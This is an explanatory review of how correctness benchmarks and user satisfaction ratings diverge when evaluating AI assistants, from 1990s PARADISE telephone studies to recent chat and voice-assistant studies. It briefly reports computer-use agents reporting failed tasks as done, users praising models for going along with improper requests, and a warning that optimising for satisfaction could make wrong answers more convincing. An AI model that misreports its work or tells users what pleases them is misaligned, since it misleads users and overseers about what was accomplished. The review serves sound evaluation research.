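# Correctness Benchmarks and User Satisfaction in the Evaluation of AI Assistants

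## What benchmarks count, what users rate, and why the two can differ

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Alexa, are programs that answer requests or carry out tasks for people who type or speak to them in ordinary language. Developers compare assistants mostly by correctness, meaning how often each one gives the right answer or finishes the job on problems prepared in advance. Users also care how long the exchange took, how much they had to read, and whether the reply sounded helpful or bureaucratic. Researchers have measured both correctness and user satisfaction since the telephone systems of the 1990s, and the assistant that does best on one does not always do best on the other.

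Suppose a user says that their train leaves at 14:10, the station is 45 minutes away, and they want to arrive 20 minutes early, then asks when to set off. The right answer is 13:05. One assistant spends a paragraph explaining why it is important to allow for travel time, restates the figures under headings, works through the subtraction, adds a disclaimer about traffic, and gives 13:05 in its last line. Another replies that 13:15 will leave plenty of time and wishes the user a good trip.

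On a benchmark, the long answer scores 1 and the short one scores 0, regardless of their other qualities. A user who rates answers as they arrive might well give the long one 3 out of 5 and the short one 5. The short answer's mistake leaves the user ten fewer minutes to spare, but they still catch the train and may never find out about it.

A *correctness benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and an assistant's score is the share it gets right. For tasks that require action, such as booking a table, the measure is *task completion*, or whether the assistant achieved the result the user asked for. Researchers check this against a record of the required outcome. *Overall satisfaction* is a single judgement, by a user or a rater, of how good an interaction was. Several narrower qualities affect it. *Naturalness* is how closely the exchange resembles easy human conversation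 in wording, flow and, for speech, voice. *Efficiency* is how little time, reading and repetition the user needs to get a result. *Formality* is where the wording lies between casual and official; linguists treat it as part of register, the language that suits a situation. A quality's *weight* is how much overall satisfaction changes with that quality when the others stay fixed. Researchers estimate it by regression.

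The division between correctness and satisfaction predates chatbots. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard that defines usability, splits it into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals", which covers both correctness and task completion. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. By this definition, the same answer can satisfy one person and disappoint another who expected more.

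### Three ways to collect satisfaction

The oldest way to measure user satisfaction is to ask users. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven chat products in late 2025 and received 388 responses, of which 237 supplied the ratings. On a five-point scale, Claude averaged 3.80 and ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78 each. This tie is hard to interpret, because a five-point scale may compress real differences. The respondents came largely from Reddit forums and professional networks, and most used AI daily. People who disliked a product enough to drop it are also less likely to have rated it.

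In the same survey, ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who had tried another assistant first gave it 2.82. That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated products in the survey (Llama came last, at 2.95). Awan and colleagues suggest that a first assistant sets the standard for later ones, but self-selection could produce the same pattern. Either way, a product's average rating depends heavily on who answers. Another limitation, noted in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), is that a single rating at the end of a conversation cannot identify which reply pleased or annoyed the user.

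Pairwise votes avoid the rating scale. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and ranks them. Because the same person judges both answers to the same request, this method removes much of the trouble with questionnaires. But visitors come to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared Arena conversations with WildChat, a collection of logs from people who used GPT models for daily tasks in exchange for free access. The Arena conversations were shorter and had more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Votes on isolated answers also do not measure price, interface or reliability over months of use.

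The remaining method is to watch what people do inside the product. The most direct signal comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but hardly anyone presses them because, as *UXBench* (2026) observes, doing so brings the user little immediate benefit. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. So the researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify the mood of each follow-up message. This gave a signal on about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative, and the labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked.

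Data on user behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. For example, a user who leaves quickly may have found the answer or given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, found that fixed assumptions about what a behaviour means did not carry over directly to those summaries. Even explicit praise can mislead, as Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. All these signals record users' perceptions, and users can be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand or pleased by a subtly wrong one. Nam and colleagues call this problem fundamental to any evaluation based on feedback.

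### Four reasons for divergence

Users may be unable to check an answer, especially if they asked because they could not work it out themselves. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. It ran 74 tasks on nine models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B, MiniMax M3 and Muse Glimmer 30B. Another language model played 44 different users, who phrased the requests in their own words and rated the results. Of 800 failed attempts at tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, the simulated users judged 56% done when the agent reported back, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Because no humans took part, the figures are little evidence of how often people miss errors, but they show that a rating can depend on whether the user has seen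 the evidence.

Users can judge effort and tone, by contrast, without checking anything. The user who received the long train answer notices its length while reading it. In the dissatisfied exchanges that *UXBench Pro* (2026) collected, verbosity, misread intentions and unfinished tasks together made up 63.8% of the failures, and factual errors only 6.8%. But when Awan and colleagues asked people to name the most frustrating limitation of chat models, fabricated content came first with 22.4% of 170 answers, well ahead of slowness (8.2%) and verbosity (7.6%). These results may both be accurate, because a long answer annoys users immediately, but a false one annoys them only once they discover the error, perhaps days after the conversation, when only a questionnaire can record it. This explanation is conjecture, and the two groups of users also differed in other ways.

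A benchmark may also set tasks that few users would bring. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, sorted the 100 most common work tasks from over four million Claude prompts into six kinds of use. Reviewing existing work, such as checking an email for tone, was relevant to 58.9% of this usage, but they found no widely adopted benchmark for it or for data structuring, such as converting a reference list from one citation style to another. Hardly any benchmark measured the time or effort an assistant saves. Newer benchmarks may have filled some of these gaps since their 2025 search. The wording of a task can also affect results. When the simulated users in PersonaCUABench rephrased benchmark instructions as their characters would, average task completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441, with declines for all nine models.

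Some of that drop was not failure, because the answer key may require an outcome the user did not want. In one case, an older user wanted to hire someone on a freelancing site but asked to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent, running on MiniMax M3, stopped before sending the offer. The checker required a sent offer and recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave a rating of 5 out of 5. Stops that the user had requested accounted for 11.2% of the cases in which a rephrased request scored below the original. Completed requests did not always earn the top rating, either. Of the 646 rephrased requests that agents completed in full, 62.7% earned it, compared with 84.1% of completed requests in the original wording.

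People produce such mismatches even without role-play. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants had personal definitions of correctness, which changed as they worked, while most agent benchmarks allow only one right answer. In one benchmark task, the assistant must compare shipping prices, and the expected answer depends on an unstated assumption that the parcel is not going to a home address. A user posting a birthday present to a home address would need a different answer, and an assistant that gave it would be marked wrong. The user's judgement is a better guide than the benchmark here, though it was a worse one in the train example, so a disagreement between the two measures does not by itself show which one to distrust.

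### Divergence and tradeoff

A *divergence* exists when two measures rank assistants or answers differently. A *tradeoff* exists when raising one measure lowers the other. A divergence does not imply a tradeoff. The two train answers have different faults, so the benchmark scores one higher and the user rates the other higher. But there is no tradeoff in this case, because a third assistant could reply "Leave at 13:05, and have a good trip" and earn both the 1 from the benchmark and the 5 from the user.

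Showing a tradeoff requires changing the assistant, for instance by training it harder on user approval, and measuring whether correctness falls. Awan and colleagues describe fabrication and excessive content filtering, the two most frequent frustrations in their survey, as a direct engineering tradeoff. Their evidence is that 38 responses mentioned one and 26 mentioned the other. These counts are equally compatible with a tradeoff and with assistants that could improve on both at once.

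### Single conversations and averages

Whether correctness and satisfaction agree also depends on whether we compare conversations or assistants. At the *conversation level*, they agree if users liked the conversations in which an assistant was correct. At the *model level*, they agree if the assistants with the best average correctness also have the best average satisfaction. The two measures can agree at one level and disagree at the other. In the following invented example, three assistants each have four conversations, and users rate every conversation from 1 to 5.

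| Assistant | Ratings when the answer was correct | Ratings when the answer was wrong | Share correct | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 75% | 4.0 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 50% | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 25% | 2.0 |

The last two columns rank the assistants identically, and the correlation between them is 1. (A correlation runs from −1, where one measure falls as the other rises, through 0, where they are unrelated, to 1, where they rise together.) Yet within each assistant, correctness and satisfaction are unrelated. A's users gave an average rating of 4 to its correct answers and 4 to its wrong one, while B's users averaged 3 for both kinds of answer and C's users averaged 2. Pooling all twelve conversations gives a correlation of about 0.29, which comes entirely from the differences between assistants. Perhaps A's developers had the money to make it both more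 accurate and more pleasant, and users responded only to the pleasantness.

Statisticians have known about this problem since 1950, when Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that correlations between group averages cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. In the 1930 US census, foreign-born people were somewhat more likely than others to be illiterate, with a correlation of .118. But across the country's nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was negative, at −.619.

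Studies of ordinary software show smaller shifts. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) used raw data from 73 studies and found a correlation of only .164 between effectiveness and satisfaction at the least averaged level available. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) found a closer link in 90 usability tests, mostly of simple productivity tasks. Completion and satisfaction correlated at .42 on average among users attempting the same task, and at .68 when each task's averages were compared across tasks. When users gave one rating at the end of the session instead of one after each task, the correlation with completion was only .24.

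*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas in language model research for correlating two measures when several models respond to the same requests. To compute a *system-level* correlation, one averages each model's scores over all the requests, on both measures, and correlates the averages. This is the model level. To compute a *sample-level* correlation, one correlates the models' scores on the two measures within each request, then averages the results. This is close to the conversation level, but it requires every model to respond to identical requests, which rarely happens with live users.

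A benchmark can be a good guide to which assistant people will prefer without being a good guide to which of its answers they will like. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared scores across models, looked for areas of human evaluation that few or no standard benchmarks tracked, and found none. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* examined individual search summaries and found that automatic quality scores generally correlated only weakly with the satisfaction users reported.

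## Telephone assistants of the 1990s: estimating what users weight

In 1995 Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two telephone agents that gave out train times. Agent A checked what it had heard before going on ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while Agent B included the check in its next question and relied on the caller to object. Agent A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino concluded that Agent A was more robust, but they could not tell whether its higher success rate mattered more than Agent B's speed.

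*PARADISE* ("paradigm for dialogue system evaluation", 1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs, proposed using callers' own ratings to work out what matters to them. People call one or more agents and rate their satisfaction afterwards. Researchers record how successful and how laborious each call was, then use a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the ratings. The agents of the period were very different from today's language models. They recognised a limited vocabulary, followed a script of prompts and often misheard.

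### From a phone call to an equation

Before a call, researchers give the caller a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano. They list the facts that caller and agent have to exchange in a table, known as an attribute value matrix. For this scenario, the correct table has four rows: departure city (Torino), arrival city (Milano), part of the day (evening) and departure time (8 pm). The caller supplies the first three and the agent supplies the time. After the call, the researchers fill in the table again with what the two sides communicated and compare it with the correct version. This comparison doesn't take into account how the conversation reached its result. In two sample dialogues adapted from Danieli and Gerbino, the conversation with Agent A takes 23 utterances and the one with Agent B takes 10, but both end with identical tables.

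Some entries will be right by luck, since an agent that guesses between morning and evening is right half the time. Walker and colleagues therefore measure task success with kappa (κ), a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of entries that match the correct ones. P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Researchers estimate P(E) by squaring each value's share of the correct entries and adding the squares. Kappa is 1 if every entry matches and 0 if the agent does no better than chance. The paper calculates κ for 100 imaginary calls to each agent, or 400 entries apiece. Agent A gets 79.5% of them right and would get 7.9% right by chance, so its κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or 0.777. Agent B gets 59% right, for a κ of 0.555.

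The chance figure is so low because the calculation pools all 14 possible cities, parts of the day and times. Walker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that pooling can inflate kappa. For the departure city alone, Agent A's kappa is 0.70. Kappa is also the same for any correct train, whether the agent suggests a slow local train or finds the express.

A cost is anything about a call that one would want less of. Some costs measure efficiency, such as elapsed time or the number of utterances. Others measure quality, such as the number of repair utterances, which either side makes to clear up a misunderstanding. An error that the caller catches and corrects doesn't change kappa, but it adds repair utterances.

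Kappa stops at 1, while a call may take 50 utterances, so raw weights on the two would not be comparable. Researchers therefore convert each measure to a *Z score*, which is the number of standard deviations by which a call lies above or below the average:

N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation

If calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances has a Z score of −0.83. The performance of an agent is then

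Performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, and α, w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Multiple linear regression picks the weights that bring the result as close as possible to the satisfaction callers reported. Researchers then drop the measures that made no statistically significant contribution and run the regression again on the rest.

### A worked example with invented callers

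Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented ratings and call records for 16 callers, eight per agent. These data are not evidence about real callers. The averages are as follows.

| | Satisfaction (from 1 to 6) | κ | Utterances | Repair utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2.0 | 0.83 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
| Agent B | 3.5 | 0.66 | 27.8 | 10.1 |

In the first regression, kappa and repairs predict satisfaction, and the number of utterances adds nothing significant. The second regression gives

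Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

and accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction, that is, of the differences among callers' ratings. Agent A gains 0.10 from its better kappa and loses 0.54 through its repairs, for a score of −0.44. Agent B's figures are the mirror image, so it scores 0.44 and comes out ahead despite getting fewer facts right. The difference is significant only at p < .07, short of the usual threshold of .05, and the paper calls it a trend.

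In ordinary units, raising κ from 0 to 1 in these data corresponds to a gain of about 2.1 points of satisfaction, and each repair utterance to a loss of about 0.12 points. Complete success therefore matters about as much as avoiding 18 repair utterances. By these weights, Agent A should satisfy users less than Agent B, because it averages 17 more repairs and its κ is only 0.17 higher.

The agent with the better success rate has the less satisfied callers, but within each agent, callers in more successful conversations are more satisfied. Callers who got every fact right gave Agent A an average satisfaction score of 2.3 and Agent B an average of 5.5. Callers with some facts wrong gave them 1.0 and 1.5.

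At least one later survey, *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019), presents the example as an empirical result. It reports that only task success and the number of repetitions were significant in the regression, and does not mention that the callers were imaginary.

### ELVIS: fewer turns, but a slower feel

Walker, Hindle and colleagues applied the method to real calls in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*. Their system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone and came in two versions. The step-by-step version asked users whether to select messages by content or position, then whether to select by sender or subject, then which sender they wanted. In the flexible version, users could say "Read me my messages from Kim."

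Twelve people took part, six per version, and each made three calls, for a total of 36 conversations. In every call they had to find facts, such as the time and place of a meeting, in two messages. Afterwards they answered nine questions about the call, and the researchers added up the scores.

Users of the flexible version needed 15.3 turns per conversation, against 21.9 for the step-by-step version. But speech recognition was less accurate in the flexible version, with a mean score of 0.72 against 0.90, and users were more likely to find its pace too slow. The researchers suggest that the step-by-step version kept users busy with small questions, whereas any request to the flexible one might have to wait for the mail program. Elapsed time, task success and total satisfaction did not differ significantly between the versions. The number of turns was therefore a poor guide to how fast each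 version seemed to its users.

Users also needed time to learn the flexible version. Their average rating of whether they had known what they could say rose from 2.33 out of 5 after the first call to 3.67 after the third. A study with one call per person would have missed this improvement.

The regression gave

Performance = 0.63 × N(mean recognition) − 0.32 × N(user turns)

and accounted for 42% of the variance in satisfaction. Kappa dropped out, but users had completed the task in 33 of the 36 conversations. When nearly everyone succeeds, success cannot explain why some people were happier than others. It would be wrong to conclude that users did not care whether they found Kim's message. The equation also scores the step-by-step version higher, at 0.21 to −0.21, although the satisfaction ratings themselves showed no significant difference.

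### TOOT: success and satisfaction rise together

Failures were more common with TOOT, which looked up train schedules over the phone. For *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan recruited 20 AT&T summer employees who were new to such systems and had each look for four trains, which produced 80 conversations. Half the users could say "change strategy" at any point to make TOOT ask more specific questions or confirm more of what it heard, while the other half kept the settings they started with.

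Users who could change the strategy found the right train in 80% of their conversations, compared with 55% for users who could not. Their satisfaction was also higher, at 31.6 compared with 26.7 on a scale from 8 to 40. Litman and Pan assigned users to the two groups at random, so this is reasonable evidence that being able to change the strategy improved both correctness and satisfaction.

The full equation was

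User satisfaction = 0.45 × N(mean recognition) + 0.33 × N(task success) − 0.14 × N(elapsed time)

and it accounted for 55% of the variance. If two conversations were equal in task success and length, but TOOT's recognition was one standard deviation better in one of them, the equation predicts a satisfaction score 0.45 standard deviations higher for that one. Time had less than a third of that weight. Litman and Pan took this as a reason to doubt the common assumption that efficiency is central to performance.

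Among users who started with TOOT's most cautious settings, speech recognition was slightly worse for those who could change strategy than for those who could not (83% against 88%). Yet those who could change strategy were no less willing to use TOOT regularly. Litman and Pan speculate that people tolerate a small loss of quality in return for a sense of control, but each group had only five users, too few to confirm this.

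### Problems with reading the weights

The weight of 0.45 in the TOOT equation shows how recognition and satisfaction varied together in these calls. A better recogniser might raise satisfaction by more or less than that, because the experiment randomised the option to change strategy but not how well TOOT recognised each caller's speech. The callers it misrecognised may also have been less patient, or less familiar with what such a system could do. The equation therefore doesn't establish that engineers should improve recognition before speed.

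The questionnaire is another difficulty. TOOT's satisfaction measure adds up the scores from eight questions, including whether the system understood what the user said and whether the schedule was easy to find, so we would expect recognition and task success to predict the total. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), discuss an earlier objection that the questions are not based on theory or good empirical work, and that adding up the answers makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. They found that the significant predictors changed considerably when they replaced the total with a different sum or a single question.

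Because the equation is additive, it implies that a minute saved is worth the same whether or not the caller got the right train. This seems unlikely, since a caller who quickly gets the wrong train has little reason to value the speed. Walker and colleagues added the terms because success and the costs appeared to contribute independently, but they allowed that later data might require interaction terms.

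Weights are harder to estimate when measures rise and fall together. In the invented example, utterances and repairs correlate at 0.91, because a call with 30 repair utterances is bound to be long. A regression can hardly separate annoyance at repairs from annoyance at length. Researchers usually drop one of any pair of measures that correlates above 0.7. This makes the weights more stable, but the remaining measure's weight then includes the effect of the dropped one, so researchers still cannot tell which one bothered users.

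A weight also depends on how much the measure varied in the sample. ELVIS is the extreme case, because almost everyone succeeded and task success therefore barely varied. If a recogniser never misheard, recognition accuracy would have no weight in the equation, even though users would still care just as much about being understood. For the same reason, a measure with a larger weight than another in the same equation is not necessarily the one users care about more in general.

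Finally, the samples were small. The 36 ELVIS conversations came from 12 people, and three conversations with one person provide less information than conversations with three different people. The fit can also depend on how researchers analyze the data. In one of Hajdinjak and Mihelič's own experiments, removing outliers raised the variance explained from 44% to 58%.

### Whether the weights carry over

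Once researchers know the weights, they can in principle predict satisfaction from call records instead of asking users for ratings. This works only if the weights also hold for other systems and users, which Walker and colleagues warned in 1997 against assuming.

In an early test, *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE* (Walker, Kamm and Litman, 2000) pooled 544 conversations with ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE, a system for voice dialling and messaging. Deriu and colleagues reproduce the results. An equation fitted to ELVIS ratings explained 42% of their variance and transferred fairly well to the other systems, explaining 55% on TOOT and 36% on ANNIE. However, all three systems came from the same laboratory, which should have made transfer easier. An equation fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variance when applied to experienced ANNIE users.

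The predictors could change even for a single system. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* repeated the regression for ELVIS on about 200 conversations. Task completion, which had dropped out of the 36-conversation equation, was now a significant predictor, along with recognition, interruptions by the user and the share of utterances the system rejected. The number of user turns was no longer significant.

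Two pairs of studies can be compared more closely because the researchers in each pair used the same questionnaire twice for the same kind of task. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) covers travel-planning systems funded by the US military's research agency. Hajdinjak and Mihelič studied a Slovenian weather service in which a hidden human listened to callers, so that misheard words would not hide the effects of other factors.

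| Study | Sample | Weights on satisfaction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, 2000 | 662 calls | Task completion 0.43, sentence accuracy 0.21, task duration −0.15, length of system turns 0.14 | 38% |
| Travel planning, 2001 | 1,242 calls | Task duration −0.44, system words per turn 0.41, task completion 0.32, sentence errors −0.17, overlapping speech −0.15, user words per turn 0.04 | 27% |
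| Weather, human choosing the replies | 76 users | Replies that no data were available −0.69, replies steering the user to available data −0.16 | 58% |
| Weather, software choosing the replies | 68 users | Share of checking questions −0.30, elapsed time −0.23, κ 0.18 | 26% |

In travel planning, completion, recognition, duration and how much the system said at a time mattered most in both 2000 and 2001, but their weights changed, and the weight of duration nearly tripled. In 2000, recruits called all nine systems over nine days, mostly to book assigned trips. In 2001, frequent travellers used one system for six months, and more than half the calls were about trips they intended to take. Perhaps people mind delay more when the trip is real. But the 2001 calls also included complicated itineraries that took longer to arrange, and a wider spread of durations could raise the weight even if users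 minded delay no more than before.

The two weather equations have no predictor in common. In the first experiment, by far the strongest predictor of dissatisfaction was how often users were told that the information they wanted was not available. The service had sparse data, so such a reply could be perfectly correct and score well on a benchmark. In the second experiment, the software steered users towards data the service did have, and "no data" replies no longer predicted dissatisfaction. The comparison is not clean, because the users also differed, but it suggests that reaching a dead end annoyed people, and that a system can offer a way out without giving a false answer.

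PARADISE also omits things people value in a conversation with another person. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied it to conversations between librarians and library users, and found that success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. How often the two speakers talked over each other when off topic was somewhat predictive, presumably because it reflected rapport.

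*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021) describes PARADISE as by then mostly a reference point for newer methods, though researchers still run regressions of this kind on voice assistants and on public votes. When there is no task, such models can fit badly even with plenty of data. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) used about 32,000 rated conversations with Athena, a chatbot that talked with Alexa users about topics such as films and comics. A linear equation explained 7.4% of the variance in ratings, and the best model tested, a small neural language model, explained about 14%. TOOT's users were less satisfied with longer calls. Athena's developers wanted long conversations, since users could stop whenever they got bored, but length and rating correlated at only 0.13.

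A recent study applied the method to a language model assistant. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, had programmers use GitHub Copilot CLI to judge whether a medical records program met privacy and security requirements. Copilot's verdicts matched those of experts poorly, with an F1 score of 0.38 where 1 is perfect, but the programmers' average agreement with them was 3.27 out of 4. From 32 conversations and 21 candidate predictors, the researchers arrived at

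Satisfaction = −0.58 × N(words per response) − 0.49 × N(turns giving information) + 0.42 × N(proactive turns)

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues removed task success last, at p = .134, and concluded that being correct did not drive satisfaction. With so few conversations, however, this result is compatible with a substantial weight on success. They also read the second term, the number of turns giving information, as a sign that users dislike having information dumped on them. But that number correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, which they had dropped for that reason, so users may simply have disliked long conversations. The negative weight on words per response is better supported, though it is the opposite of what the travel-planning studies found for system turns on the telephone. The researchers warn against optimising an agent for their equation because they expect that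 its wrong answers would become more convincing but no less frequent.

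## Voice assistants: 40 benchmark tasks against 776 live conversations

Telephone agents of the 1990s often misheard their callers, and recognition accuracy had the largest weight in the equations for both ELVIS and TOOT. Today's voice assistants mishear much less. They run on *large audio models*, which are language models that accept speech as input and sometimes produce it. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) asked users what bothers them now and tested how well benchmark scores predict their satisfaction.

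### The benchmark and the conversations

Gan and colleagues ran 18 models on 40 tasks from five existing benchmarks, nearly 16,000 items in all. The models had to transcribe speech, answer trivia questions, recognise emotions, refuse harmful requests and classify voice disorders. Each task's score ran from 0 to 1, and a model's benchmark score was its average over the 40 tasks. Most tasks measure correctness, but one measures response time, and five scores come from UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural a voice will sound to listeners.

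Seven of the models then talked with people. GPT-4o-audio and GPT-4o-mini-audio produced their own speech. The other five used the default voice of a separate OpenAI program, GPT-4o-mini-tts. Four of these (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral Small and Ultravox v0.4) processed the user's audio directly, while GPT-4o-mini received a transcript. Newer models have superseded all seven.

The 776 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each had one conversation of up to ten minutes, with a randomly assigned assistant and scenario. A fifth of the conversations were open chat. Two fifths had a goal adapted from real chatbot logs, such as planning a week of meals and workouts. The other two fifths required the assistant to act in simulated apps. In one scenario, the participant had just been to a food festival and wanted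 the assistant to post about it, retweet another visitor and like similar posts. Software checked each step and displayed progress on screen.

Afterwards participants rated overall satisfaction, speech understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness from 1 to 6. Naturalness included whether the replies were suitably concise. The instructions on the rating page were to be critical and to reserve 6 for outstanding experiences, which probably lowered the averages. Participants earned at most $2.50 for their time, plus a $1 bonus for completing an assigned task. Because they were paid for success and could watch a progress display, they may have cared more about success than someone booking a flight at home.

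### Equal benchmark scores, unequal ratings

Across the seven assistants, benchmark score and overall satisfaction correlated at 0.85.

| Assistant | Benchmark score | Satisfaction | Naturalness | Steps completed in app tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.575 | 4.98 | 4.37 | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.66 | 4.22 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.498 | 4.51 | 4.13 | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.575 | 4.21 | 4.00 | 36.6% |
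| Voxtral Small | 0.507 | 3.98 | 3.85 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 0.466 | 3.69 | 3.55 | 55.7% |
| Ultravox v0.4 | 0.384 | 3.34 | 3.06 | 30.1% |

The correlation of 0.85 is uncertain because it is based on only seven assistants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Leaving out Ultravox, which came last on both measures, lowers the correlation to about 0.72.

GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni had the same benchmark score, but their satisfaction ratings differed by 0.77 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral on the benchmark but had a higher satisfaction rating than either.

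Qwen3-Omni's verbosity is part of the explanation. Among its users who voiced some dissatisfaction, 27.1% complained of it, compared with 17.2% across all assistants. Qwen3-Omni also did much less of what people asked, completing 36.6% of the steps in the app tasks, against 67.7% for GPT-4o-audio. The benchmark average was unlikely to reveal this, because only one of its 40 tasks involved calling functions in apps, while three involved ranking the pronunciation, fluency and prosody of people speaking English as a second language. The benchmark may fall short partly because users care about conversational quality, as Gan and colleagues suggest, but some of the shortfall comes from testing correctness on the wrong tasks.

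Step completion was also an imperfect guide to satisfaction. In the conversations with app tasks, the two correlated at 0.87 across the seven assistants. But GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni, and its users were no more satisfied (3.52 against 3.73, a difference within the margin of error). Users' ratings of task effectiveness didn't always match the steps completed either. Qwen3-Omni's users rated its effectiveness a full point higher than Voxtral's users rated Voxtral's, though Voxtral completed slightly more steps. Each assistant had only 35 to 45 of these conversations, and a few of the 21 possible pairs will look odd by chance. Still, the effectiveness rating is a user's opinion and can't replace a measure of task completion.

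Poor speech quality could lower users' ratings considerably. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o-mini-audio had similar benchmark scores, but users rated GPT-4o-mini-audio, which produced its own speech, 0.82 points lower than GPT-4o-mini, which used a separate voice program. Among dissatisfied users, 30.9% of those using GPT-4o-mini-audio said its voice or language was inconsistent, compared with 6.2% of those using GPT-4o-mini.

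### Frequent complaints and strong predictors

Participants also explained their ratings in writing or aloud. GPT-5.2 found some dissatisfaction or suggested improvement in 621 of 741 comments and sorted them into 25 categories; a comment could fall into more than one. The most common category was robotic or unnatural speech, at 42.8%. Stilted flow appeared in 18.8% and verbosity in 17.2%, and 56.7% of the comments mentioned at least one of the three. Gan and colleagues also report 78.9%, but that figure counts a comment twice if it mentions two of these faults. Failure to carry out the task appeared in 23.7%, poor speech recognition in 8.7% and incorrect information in 4.7%.

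Across the 776 conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.781 with task effectiveness, 0.773 with response quality, 0.669 with understanding and 0.626 with naturalness. Gan and colleagues conclude from these correlations that users put function ahead of naturalness. This seems to conflict with their conclusion from the complaints that users weight naturalness and efficiency at least as heavily as correctness.

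Both sets of figures can be right, because a complaint count reflects how often people notice a fault, while a correlation reflects how well a quality separates satisfied from dissatisfied users. Suppose 100 people use an assistant that they would all rate 6 if it had no faults. Its voice sounds robotic in 40 conversations, which lowers the rating by half a point each time. It fails the task in 10, which lowers the rating by three points, and the two faults are unrelated. Robotic speech is then four times as common a complaint as failure, but its correlation with satisfaction is only about −0.26, compared with −0.96 for failure. If the voice sounded robotic in all 100 conversations, it would no longer help predict satisfaction, as happened with task success for ELVIS, although fixing it would raise every rating by half a point.

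The HUMANS conversations were somewhat like this. All seven assistants had lower average ratings for naturalness than for overall satisfaction, and five shared a voice. Task success varied much more, from near-complete failure to full completion. Many of the complaints were also mild. One participant mentioned slow replies but called the experience otherwise quite pleasant, and GPT-5.2 still counted the comment among the 621.

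Correlations between ratings are not weights, either. A weight holds the other qualities fixed, whereas a correlation also picks up whatever tends to accompany the quality in question. Conversations with high-quality responses were usually effective as well (the two ratings correlated at 0.793), so each of them gets some credit for the other. Gan and colleagues do not report weights, but their correlations are sufficient to calculate them on the same standardised scale as PARADISE's:

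| Rating | Correlation with satisfaction | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task effectiveness | 0.781 | 0.37 |
| Response quality | 0.773 | 0.26 |
| Naturalness | 0.626 | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.669 | 0.14 |

Naturalness has about half the weight of effectiveness. It has more weight than understanding, despite its lower correlation, because it overlaps less with the other ratings.

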